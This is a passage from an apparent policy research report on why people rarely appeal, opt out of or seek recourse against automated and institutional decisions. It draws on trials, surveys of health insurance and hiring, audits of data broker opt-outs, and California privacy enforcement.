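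The 78% is a share of people who had chosen to visit the website. The researchers sent 45,200 postcards to recruit the 645 households, a response rate of 1.4%. Giving every visitor the chatbot would have produced only about 1.3 additional appeals per 1,000 postcards. As with the SNAP helpline, most of the people who might have benefited never reached the chatbot.

The effect was smaller for homeowners with less education, cheaper homes or a minority background. These estimates are imprecise, but they all suggest a wider gap in who appeals. *My Taxes are Too Darn High* discusses how cheap help could instead narrow such gaps if it is aimed at disadvantaged households. The chatbot results are compatible with this, because the chatbot was available to every household in its group, not just disadvantaged ones.

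The trial may underestimate what AI can do. In a related survey, 40% of Texas homeowners who had appealed without an agent had already used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT. If some households in the comparison group did the same, the 9-point difference measures the value of a specialised chatbot over the tools people already have. But some households may have used the chatbot instead of a human agent, which would raise the number of appeals filed without an agent but not the total. The difference also doesn't show whether more households won their appeals.

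AI could also reduce the effort of opting out. California's privacy law lets people authorise an agent to send opt-out requests for them, and software could find the right companies and fill in their forms. The person would then make one decision instead of hundreds, as with a browser-level setting or California's deletion platform. There seems to be no randomised evidence on how many more people opt out when they can use such an agent.

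### If everyone can appeal cheaply

If appeals become easier to write, they could overwhelm the people who review them. Suppose an office has enough staff to spend an hour on each of 100 appeals a month. If AI tools raise the number to 300, the staff can spend 20 minutes on each appeal or let 200 wait. Some people with good cases, including those who wrote their own appeals, might then lose because nobody read their evidence properly.

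The Dallas trial was far too small to cause such a problem, since a 9-point increase among about 320 households is about 29 more appeals. A tool that millions of people already have on their phones could have a much larger effect. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. If that share doubled, insurers would have to handle about 470,000 more appeals a year.

Institutions may respond with automation of their own. Datagrid's *Revolutionize Tax Appeals* advertises AI agents that process property tax appeals and generate the decision letters, leaving staff to concentrate on complex cases. This marketing shows that such products are on sale, but not that they work well or that many authorities use them. If one AI system writes an appeal and another answers it, the homeowner may get little more than a second automated decision.

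Laws that guarantee human review offer some protection against this. How much depends on the time the reviewer has, because someone who approves an AI-written reply after a few seconds is unlikely to notice what the system missed.

More appeals could also improve the original decisions. An insurer that wrongly denies a treatment pays nothing for the mistake if the patient doesn't appeal. If most patients appealed, careless denials would cost the insurer more and it might make fewer of them. The trials changed the behaviour of too few people to force institutions to respond, so they cannot show whether institutions would hire reviewers, automate their replies or make better decisions.

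### From a form to four months of repayments

Rejecting cookies takes seconds, and applying for SNAP takes perhaps an hour and some documents. But the applicant with $3,250 of debt would have to pay $2,250, and Path to Apple Card originally gave participants four months to finish. The trials are therefore most informative about the steps before her first payment.

More applicants would probably read the reasons for a refusal if the lender put them in the letter than if it invited applicants to request them within 60 days. The cookie trial supports this, but its two-thirds reduction is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because a refused applicant cares more about a loan than most people care about cookies. The credit-builder trial, in which an extra step cut uptake by more than half, is a closer comparison.

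A short letter that states what the applicant stands to gain would also be worth testing. In both the tax-credit and the property tax trials, information about money made people more likely to act. A lender would have to be more careful than a tax agency not to exaggerate the applicant's chances, though. An eligible worker who returns the worksheet can be fairly sure of a payment, but an applicant persuaded by the letter could spend money paying off her debt and still be refused.

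Personal help and AI tools are likely to be more useful for appeals than for recourse. An adviser can complete most of a SNAP application for a caller, and a chatbot can help choose the evidence for an appeal. Either could explain which debt to pay off first, but the applicant would still have to pay it. Suppose that 30 out of 100 refused applicants start to repay and half of them finish. If help doubled the number who start, but only a fifth of the additional 30 could afford to finish, the number who finish would rise from 15 to 21. A trial that counted only the people who started would show uptake doubling.

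Defaults are even harder to transfer. An insurer can forward an appeal automatically, as Medicare Advantage plans do after upholding a denial, and a browser can reject cookies for its user, but a lender can't repay an applicant's debt by default. The nearest equivalent is an automatic monthly payment. It works only if the account has enough money, and it could lead to missed payments on other loans, as in the credit-builder trial.

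A lender could find out which obstacle matters most by randomly assigning refused applicants to one of four offers: the usual notice, a short letter with an exact target, the letter and an adviser, or the letter and a contribution towards their debt. If the letter alone led to many more approvals than the usual notice, applicants had mainly lacked information. If only the contribution did, they had understood what to do but couldn't afford it.

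## Surveys and interviews on why people do not act

No lender seems to have run such a trial, so the most direct evidence on why people don't act comes from asking them. The best surveys cover appeals in American health insurance, and they don't show whether software or a person made the decision. Surveys of job applicants deal with automated decisions more directly, but they mostly measure opinions.

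### Naming, blaming and claiming

A theory from the sociology of law helps to sort people's reasons for not acting. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide the path to a dispute into three steps. Naming is recognising that an experience has been harmful. Blaming is holding a person or organisation responsible and believing that something could be done about the harm. Claiming is asking that person or organisation for a remedy.

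Felstiner and colleagues give the example of shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. These workers had long taken it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job. They named the harm when they began to see it as a disease. Those who then held the employer or the manufacturer responsible had moved on to blaming. Felstiner and colleagues argue that most people who drop out do so in these early stages, before any official hears about the problem.

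Automated decisions make naming harder because a wrongful refusal can look like a correct one. A job applicant who never hears back can't tell whether other candidates were better or the software misread her résumé. Blaming is harder because the employer, the company that sold it the software and the firms that supplied the data may share responsibility.

*Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023) uses interviews, court records and press investigations to study how people contest automated decisions about public benefits. Claimants struggled to identify errors because they lacked explanations, did not understand the systems and found it futile to question them at hearings. They tended to see the automated decision as an anomaly that contradicted their earlier experience. First-time applicants have no earlier decision for comparison, so they may find errors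 harder to notice.

Some errors are also invisible to claimants. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail*, examined 71 court cases and traced wrong results to faults in translating legal rules into code. A claimant would be unlikely to spot such a fault from a letter. These cases include only people who sued, so they can't be used to estimate how many others stopped before suing.

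### Not knowing that a system decided

Enhancv, a company that sells résumé-writing software, asked job applicants whether the employer had disclosed that it used AI to evaluate them. According to Enhancv, 68.5% said no, 16.2% didn't know, 9.7% said the employer had told them clearly, and 5.6% had found it in the fine print. Some of the 68.5% may have applied to employers that used no AI, so the survey doesn't measure how many applicants AI evaluated without their knowledge.

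Applicants can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly blame a machine for a rejection. Gorick Ng, a career adviser at Harvard, told Axios (2026) that candidates now assume every rejection is automated. But BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* reports that 92% of the 25 American recruiters and HR professionals Enhancv interviewed said their systems do not automatically reject résumés for their format or content. They pointed instead to the number of applications and when people sent them. An applicant who makes this mistake might spend days rewriting her résumé for the software when she should have applied sooner.

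The recruiters' answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because software can also rank applicants. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 applications, the other 950 applicants have no chance because of their ranking, even though the software didn't formally reject them.

### Not knowing that there is an option

KFF (2023) asked 3,605 insured American adults whether they had a legal right to have an outsider, such as a government agency or an independent medical expert, review an insurer's refusal to cover care they needed. Only 40% said yes, 9% said no and 51% were unsure. The share who said yes was 58% among people with Medicare, 45% among those with Medicaid and 34% among those with private insurance. About three-quarters of all respondents did not know which government agency to ask for help.

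People do not seem to learn about their right to appeal from having a claim denied. In the same survey, 69% of people with a recent denied claim did not know whether they had this right (Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues, 2023, *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*). Private insurers have to explain the right when they deny a claim, so many people must have overlooked, misunderstood or forgotten the explanation.

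People who don't appeal often give uncertainty as the reason. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of insured adults under 65. Of those whose insurer refused to cover care a doctor had recommended, 43% said they or their doctor had appealed. Of those billed for care they thought was free or covered, 45% contacted the insurer or the clinic to challenge the bill. The table shows why the others did not act, and respondents could choose more than one reason.

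| Reason for not acting | Denied care | Unexpected bill |
|---|---|---|
| Not sure they had the right | 45% | 54% |
| Not sure whom to contact | 40% | 25% |
| No time | 23% | 25% |
| Small amount, not worth the trouble | – | 29% |

A more prominent notice may help. Connecticut made insurers put a plain-language notice about its free assistance programme on the front page of every denial, and Pollitz and colleagues report that more people then came to the programme.

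People who don't file a formal appeal may still act in other ways. Among those who had any problem with their insurance, KFF found that 53% contacted the insurer and 45% contacted their doctor's office, but only 10% filed a formal appeal. Some 31% eventually gave up, including 22% who did nothing at all. A patient who phones the insurer to demand payment has made a claim in Felstiner and colleagues' sense, but counts of appeals won't include her.

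### Expecting to lose

Some people know they can appeal but think it would be pointless. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* draws on a survey of 4,589 privately insured adults, conducted between July and October 2025. One in five said an insurer had denied care for them or a family member in the past year, and about half of those had appealed. Many of the rest believed an appeal would make no difference.

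Of the people who challenged a refusal to approve care in advance, 30% got the care their doctor had recommended and 25% got approval for something else. Of those who challenged a refusal to pay afterwards, a third had the bill reduced or cancelled. So appeals sometimes work, but people who don't appeal may have weaker cases, and some may be right to expect that their own appeal would fail.

Offering an appeal does not always make a decision seem fairer. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal against social media moderation with no appeal. None improved participants' views of the decision's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control. In their written appeals, participants contested the decision itself. They also objected to the aims of moderation,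 the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, which a reviewer can't fix by restoring a post.

An appeal can succeed without fixing the cause of the problem. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's automated checks for false names suspended Native American users with surnames such as Brown Eyes. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the system kept suspending others until the community turned to the press. The paper also reports on nine workshops with people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists, all groups that moderation had harmed. Participants wanted representation in how platforms make decisions, better communication and more compassion. *Naming something collective does not make it so* (Hakkarainen, 2021) argues that because algorithmic discrimination is collective, legal protection against it must be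 too.

Job applicants seem to want a right to appeal. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The table shows how much each feature raised the probability that a participant chose a system that had it.

| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in percentage points |
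|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The effect of offering an appeal hardly changed as the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. If people valued appeals only as a way to correct mistakes, the effect should have grown. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value such rights partly for their own sake. Alternatively, participants may not have expected the review to catch many errors, since the researchers didn't tell them how well it worked. Either way, the popularity of appeals is a poor guide to how many people would use them.

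General distrust of automation doesn't predict use well either. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 American adults about decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages, and found that participants preferred human decisions in three of the four cases. But distrust could lead one person to demand a human review and another to conclude that the process is hopeless.

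### Fear of the consequences

The Commonwealth Fund also held focus groups with 45 people whose insurers had denied coverage. Some said their clinic had threatened to send an unpaid bill to debt collectors while they waited for the insurer to decide, and they feared for their credit scores. One participant, Oscar, paid for laboratory tests without contesting the denial because he was afraid the debt might hurt his credit.

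These accounts don't show how common such fear is. Only 5% of the people in Gupta's survey who had not appealed a denial of care chose "some other reason", which suggests that fear is rare. But frightened people may have ticked a more ordinary reason, just as Oscar began his explanation by saying that he was very busy.

Job applicants might worry more, because an employer could see a request for human review as a sign of a difficult employee. None of these surveys measures that worry. In Enhancv's survey, 31.4% said they had walked away from a job because of an AI interview. For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 job seekers, some of whom deliberately avoided certain AI systems, which the researchers called "strategic refusal". The employer's records would show no opt-out or appeal from such people,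 even though they objected strongly enough to give up a chance of a job.

### When it makes sense not to act

Some people decline to act because they would gain little, which can be a good decision. Gupta's survey suggests this is more common among people with higher incomes. The table compares people with household incomes below twice the federal poverty level with people at four times that level or more.

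| Unexpected medical bills | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the bill | 46% | 48% |
| **Reasons among those who did not** | | |
| Not sure they had the right | 58% | 45% |
| Not sure whom to contact | 28% | 23% |
| Small amount, not worth the trouble | 22% | 41% |
| No time | 16% | 36% |

Better-off and poorer people challenged bills at almost the same rate. Among those who didn't, better-off people were more likely to have weighed the money against the effort, while poorer people were more likely not to know that they could. An insurer that looked only at the number of challenges would miss this difference.

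Whether a challenge is worthwhile also depends on how hard the insurer makes it. Few people would spend an hour on the phone over a wrong $40 bill, but many would spend two minutes. If 1,000 patients pay such a bill without challenging it, each may have decided sensibly, but together they have paid $40,000 they did not owe. So even if people have good reasons not to challenge a bill, that doesn't show the procedure works well.

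Others may not appeal because they expect a different provider to accept them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) tests whether this expectation holds, using data on job applicants assessed by models from the company pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. The other 96% passed at least one assessment, which is not the same as getting a job. In a simulation where people applied more widely, some were still rejected everywhere.

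The 4% have the most to gain from contesting a decision, but it is hard for them to discover this. Each is rejected by ten different employers and may not know that the same company supplied all the models. They would naturally conclude that they are poor candidates, so they may never recognize the problem.

### The limits of self-report

The surveys give much higher appeal rates than the 0.3% in HealthCare.gov's records, partly because they count people instead of claims. In KFF's survey, 15% of people with a denied claim said they had filed a formal appeal. In the Commonwealth Fund's survey, about half of those who had a denial said they had challenged it. The Commonwealth Fund asked about denials of care that a doctor had recommended, which patients have more reason to challenge. Some respondents probably counted a phone call as an appeal.

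People also can't report a problem they never noticed. Felstiner and colleagues suggest a way to estimate how many problems go unnoticed, using the example of an imaginary population exposed to radiation. If 30% would be expected to develop cancer from the exposure but only 10% know they are ill, two-thirds of the cases have gone unnoticed. Researchers could similarly check a random sample of automated refusals for errors, then ask the people affected whether they had suspected one.

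Stated intentions predict behaviour poorly. In KFF's survey, 79% of insured adults said they would be likely to use a free assistance programme if they had a problem with their insurance. Only 3% of those who had a problem had contacted such a programme. The lack of programmes in some states can't explain most of the difference, since 31 states and the District of Columbia have one.

People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey, the response rate was 14.4% in the sample drawn from postal addresses and 1.5% in the prepaid mobile phone sample. Researchers can adjust for age or income, but people who ignore a survey may also ignore letters from their insurer. If so, the survey overstates how many people appeal.

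### Who acts less

Few of these surveys compare how often different groups act. Gupta's figures on unexpected bills do, and the differences are small. 43% of Asian adults, 44% of Black adults, 45% of white adults and 49% of Hispanic adults challenged a bill. But among those who did not, Hispanic adults were slightly more likely than white adults to be unsure of their rights (59% compared with 54%).

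Of the people who did not challenge a bill, 60% of those aged 19 to 34 were unsure that they could, compared with 45% of those aged 50 to 64. The published figures give an age breakdown only for the reasons people did not challenge a bill, so they do not show whether younger people challenge fewer bills.

KFF found that 58% of college graduates had difficulty understanding some aspect of their insurance, compared with 46% of people without a degree. KFF suggests this is because graduates more often have private plans, which can be harder to follow. Among people who took the survey in Spanish, 45% had trouble understanding their insurer's statements about what it would pay, compared with 29% of white adults. But the Spanish-speaking group was small. KFF reports that the panel supplying most of the sample included only 75 interviews in Spanish out of 2,595. People who can't understand a statement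 are presumably less likely to contest it, but these figures don't measure that.

The evidence on disability concerns applying for jobs, the stage before any appeal. Imteyaz and colleagues cite research in which only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers could complete job applications on their own. An appeal form that doesn't work with a screen reader would probably exclude many of the same people.

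Felstiner and colleagues warn that making it easier to pursue a claim can widen inequality, because the benefit goes to people who have already recognised a harm and decided whom to blame. A free lawyer or a simpler appeal form does not help an applicant who thinks their ten automated rejections were deserved.

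## Audits of whether the option works for someone who tries it

People who say it would be pointless to act are sometimes right. In an audit, a researcher tests this by taking a sample of organisations that should offer an option, looking for it on each website, counting the steps, sending a request and recording what happens. An audit can't show how many people want the option, but it can find a broken form that stops anyone who tries to use it. The organisation may have no record of those attempts.

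Most published audits cover opt-outs and requests to delete data. Few cover automated decisions, and none seems to test recourse in the strict sense.

### Finding the option

*An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion and Opt-Out Choices on 150 Websites* (Habib, Zou and colleagues, 2019) used a standard checklist to review each site's home page, privacy policy and account settings. Nearly 90% of the sites that mentioned marketing emails or targeted advertising had an opt-out, and nearly 75% had a way to delete data.

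The instructions were much worse. Over 80% of the privacy policies left out important details, such as whether opting out of targeted ads would also stop the tracking, or how long deletion would take. Less often, policies linked to pages with no opt-out or described choices that did not exist.

A researcher with a checklist knows there is something to find, but an ordinary visitor may give up after one page. The 90% is therefore closer to a measure of whether the option exists than of whether ordinary visitors can find and use it. Habib and colleagues similarly note that the ratings in JustDelete.me, a database that rated 54% of 511 web services as "easy" to leave, cover only the deletion itself and not the search for the right page.

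An early audit of AdChoices found that many pages did not have the link. Komanduri, Shay and colleagues (2011, *AdChoices?*) visited 400 pages on 100 popular American websites in March 2011, about five months after the advertising industry announced the programme. Of the 164 pages with ads that might have been based on people's browsing, only 35% carried the required notice. Some of the ads on the other pages may not have needed one, but industry estimates suggested that about 80% of ads involved this kind of targeting. On 12 of the pages that complied, the notice was a single link at the bottom.

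### Notices for job applicants

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The notice must also tell candidates how to request a different selection process, if one is available. But the city's rules do not require employers to offer one, so a candidate could follow the instructions and still not get a different process.

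Few job candidates would get as far as trying the option. Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so a motivated searcher could find a notice for about 3% of the employers. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

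The 97% of employers didn't necessarily break the law. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a notice uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public bias audit and had collected only 44 reports by early November 2024.

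The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to a summary republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city agency had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the agency found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. Complaints from candidates can't make up for weak enforcement, because a candidate who receives no notice may not know they have grounds to complain. The city has since promised more proactive enforcement.

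### Getting usable instructions

People refused credit in the United States can get reasons but may not be able to use them. Regulation B does not let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, but it does allow reason codes that don't specify how much the applicant would need to improve.

No one seems to have published an audit of how specific the reasons are in a large sample of real refusal letters. Such an audit would be harder than checking websites. The letters are private, and researchers can't easily invent applicants, because lying to a bank on a loan application is a federal crime. They could instead ask people who had recently been refused to share their letters, then count how many letters list something the person could change and how many include the size of the change needed.

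Lenders can object that exact targets would help people game the model. This is a good argument when someone can improve a feature without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by opening a savings account and leaving it empty. It is much weaker for the applicant with $3,250 of debt, because paying off $2,250 actually reduces what she owes. It is strongest in fraud detection, where precise reasons would show a thief what to change next time. A lender could therefore give targets for some features and withhold them for others.

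In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that the appeal systems on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Without a way to add an explanation, a user can't tell a reviewer that a post was satire, for example. Meta disputed that it had broken the Digital Services Act. The Act requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance, including how they handle complaints.

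### Proving who you are

Data brokers are easier to audit than New York employers because California publishes a register of them. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined how 250 of the 522 registered brokers handled requests and weighted the results to represent all 522.

| Problem with the request process | Share of brokers |
|---|---|
| Does not offer all six rights in California's privacy law | 43% |
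| Needs several forms, even for the same information | 43% |
| Requires proof of identity where the law forbids it | 37% |
| Makes people search or scroll through extra information | 30% |
| Requires a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots | 21% |
| Asks for sensitive or hard-to-find information | 20% |
| Has a broken link, email address or phone number | 10% |

One opt-out required eight CAPTCHAs in a row, including equations and rotated objects.

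Of the brokers that reported fewer requests, 55% did not offer every right, compared with 18% of those that reported more. The missing options may have kept requests down, or brokers that received few requests may not have bothered to build a full process. Either way, a low count from a broker that doesn't offer every right is poor evidence that people don't care. Some zeros in the state's 2025 register are fields that brokers left blank, which the system recorded as zero.

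For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a researcher living in California asked 454 data brokers for a copy of any data they held on the researcher. Most brokers asked for only a few details, such as a name and email address, but 45 asked for sensitive information, such as a Social Security number, an identity document or a selfie. Another 32 asked for technical details that most people would struggle to find, such as the value of a cookie. One form required a grocery store loyalty card number but accepted only email addresses in that field.

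Companies reply that they have to guard against fraud. They are right when someone requests a copy of personal data, since a stalker could otherwise get a victim's address. The argument is weaker for deletion, because an impostor could erase a record but not read it, although California still requires verification. An impostor who submits an opt-out could normally do no more harm than stop a company from selling another person's data. California therefore forbids identity checks for opt-outs and lets companies ask only for what they need to find the right record.

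Several companies went further. Honda demanded eight pieces of information for every type of request, although it generally needed only two (Inside Privacy, *Honda Settles CPPA Allegations Regarding California Consumer Privacy Act Violations*). The clothing retailer Todd Snyder asked for a photograph of the customer holding an identity document (Mondaq, *Suit Settled CPPA Brings Enforcement Against Menswear Company*). The data broker LocateSmarter asked for the last four digits of people's Social Security numbers. CalPrivacy (2026) points out that this could scare people out of making a request, which is plausible when they already don't trust the company with their data.

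Even a small verification step can stop an opt-out from taking effect. Ford ignored opt-outs unless the customer also confirmed an email address, according to CalPrivacy's *Ford to Change Practices, Pay Fine for Adding Unnecessary Friction* (2026). Someone who filled in the form but missed the email could have wrongly believed they had opted out. Ford processed the unconfirmed requests only after the agency investigated.

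### Getting an answer

In late 2025, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues tried to send a deletion request and an opt-out to all 535 registered brokers, using a different invented person for each type of request (*Let My Data Go*, 2026). The table shows why they could not contact every one.

| | Deletion | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Registered brokers | 535 | 535 |
| Duplicate registrations | 25 | 25 |
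| Asked for information the researchers could not or would not invent | 85 | 82 |
| Website or form did not work | 41 | 60 |
| No contact details for the request | 45 | 7 |
| Other reasons | 17 | 3 |
| **Requests sent** | **322** | **358** |

A real person could have got past some of these obstacles, for example by supplying a real Social Security number, but no one could have used a broken form.

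Only 97 (30%) of the 322 brokers that received a deletion request reported the outcome. The law gives them 45 days to do so. Some brokers may have treated the confirmation page on their website as their response, but confirming that a request was received doesn't show whether the data was deleted.

About 2.5% of the brokers contacted gave an erroneous reply, such as saying they had deleted data about a person who had never existed. One answered an opt-out request with a link to a page that read, "You have already chosen to opt-in". Three started sending marketing emails to the invented people.

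Brokers held no data on the invented people, so van Kempen and colleagues could not check whether a deletion really happened. Some brokers may also have ignored the requests as fake. However, 195 of the 454 brokers (43%) in the earlier study never answered, even though it used a real person. A better test would have volunteers request deletion and later ask the same brokers for a copy of their data.

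The deletion requests took about 25 hours (4.6 minutes per broker) and the opt-outs about 20 hours (3.3 minutes per broker). Computer science students sent them, so most consumers would probably be slower. In the earlier study, a request took 79 seconds on average, so these estimates depend heavily on who does the task and what counts as part of it.

California residents can replace this work with one form on the state's deletion platform, DROP. Brokers must process its requests at least every 45 days, but they do not have to undergo independent audits until 2028, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. Until then, the figures on completed deletions come largely from the brokers' own reports.

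### Choices that have no effect

Someone who turns on Global Privacy Control, the browser signal that California treats as an opt-out, doesn't have to fill in a form or prove anything, but the signal works only if websites obey it.

Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, repeatedly checked 11,708 sites with an automated browser. They looked at four kinds of record where a site can store a visitor's opt-out status. In April 2024, 45% of the sites they could test had opted the visitor out in every record the site used, compared with 44% four months earlier.

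The audit confirmed a full opt-out on roughly 15% of the sites that seemed to sell or share data. It could check only about a third of these sites, because the others had none of the four records. The true share could be higher, since a site might obey the signal without keeping such a record, or lower, if some sites recorded the opt-out and passed on the data anyway.

In a more recent audit of the tracking itself, the company webXray visited over 7,000 popular sites from a Californian internet address with the signal on. CalMatters (2026) reports that Google continued to track the visitor in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google said the audit was based on a misunderstanding of its products. Microsoft said it does stop sharing data for personalised advertising, but still needs some cookies to run its services.

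Microsoft's reply has some merit, because California's rule restricts selling and sharing data, and a cookie can serve other purposes. To decide who is right, we would need to know what each company does with the data after collecting it. WebXray also has an interest in finding violations, since it sells its tool to lawyers looking for them, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. But companies have settled several cases in which regulators alleged that the opt-out did not work.

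- At Todd Snyder, the banner for opting out appeared and then immediately vanished. The fault lasted 40 days, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States*.
- PlayOn, which sells tickets to school sports events, accepted opt-outs by phone and email but did not apply them to the trackers on its websites, as Kelley Drye's *California Continues to Actively Enforce Privacy Opt Out Rights* (2026) explains.
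- FedEx's request form did not cover online trackers either. The cookie controls that were supposed to cover them did not work properly, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026).
- At the vehicle maker Polaris, investigators clicked "Decline All" and saw the site activate a Meta tracker, as De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*, describes.

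These failures are in one way worse than a hidden opt-out button, because these customers had no reason to try again, whereas someone who can't find the button knows they haven't opted out.

### A setting that resets itself

A user's choice can also take effect and then be reset. In *Bits of Freedom v Meta*, a Dutch digital rights group sued over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Both apps had a feed that did not rely on profiling, as the Digital Services Act requires, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users moved to another section or reopened the app.

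On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta's option did not meet the Act's requirements. The Act requires the choice to be directly and easily accessible, and it prohibits designs that impair people's ability to make free decisions. The court found that a choice that does not last conflicts with the Act's aim of giving users real control over what they see. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep the user's choice, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. This was an interim ruling in urgent proceedings shortly before a Dutch election, and Meta said it would appeal.

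Companies sometimes have a good reason to let a choice expire, such as when a shared device passes to another person. That would not justify resetting the choice each time the same logged-in user opens the app.

### Enforcement in California

A regulator can make companies fix the problems that audits find. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists 12 companies between late September 2025 and the end of August 2026. Eight of the cases fell only under the Delete Act, which requires data brokers to register. In November 2026, the agency turned to large companies whose opt-outs allegedly failed, including FedEx (fined $2.975 million) and the car rental company Hertz (fined $1.55 million).

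These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often, because the agency chooses whom to investigate and the companies settled. Compliance with the browser signal is improving "steadily, albeit slowly", according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026). From January 2027, browsers in California must offer the signal, so many more people may send it. If websites ignore it as often as the audits suggest, the number of opt-out requests will rise much faster than the number of people protected.

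The agency has begun asking for better records. Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter and publish how many opt-out requests came from browser signals, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). That count will help separate people who sent Hertz a request themselves from those whose browser sent it for them.

Fines may be weakest against the forms that deter the most people. The law caps the fine for each violation, and the number of violations depends partly on how many customers the practice affected, as the CPPA (2025) explained when it fined Honda $632,500. If a form puts nearly everyone off, few people will submit a request that the company can mishandle, so there may be fewer violations to fine. But the agency fined LocateSmarter $116,490, partly for registering late, even though only a handful of people had asked to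 opt out.

An order against the clothing company Filson avoids the problem for now, because its Californian customers do not have to opt out of the sale of their data. Filson must stop selling data from Californians' devices to advertising technology companies, or sharing it with them, until it can certify that it complies with the agency's requirements. Filson said it could not afford a multi-million-dollar fine, so it will pay $217,987.
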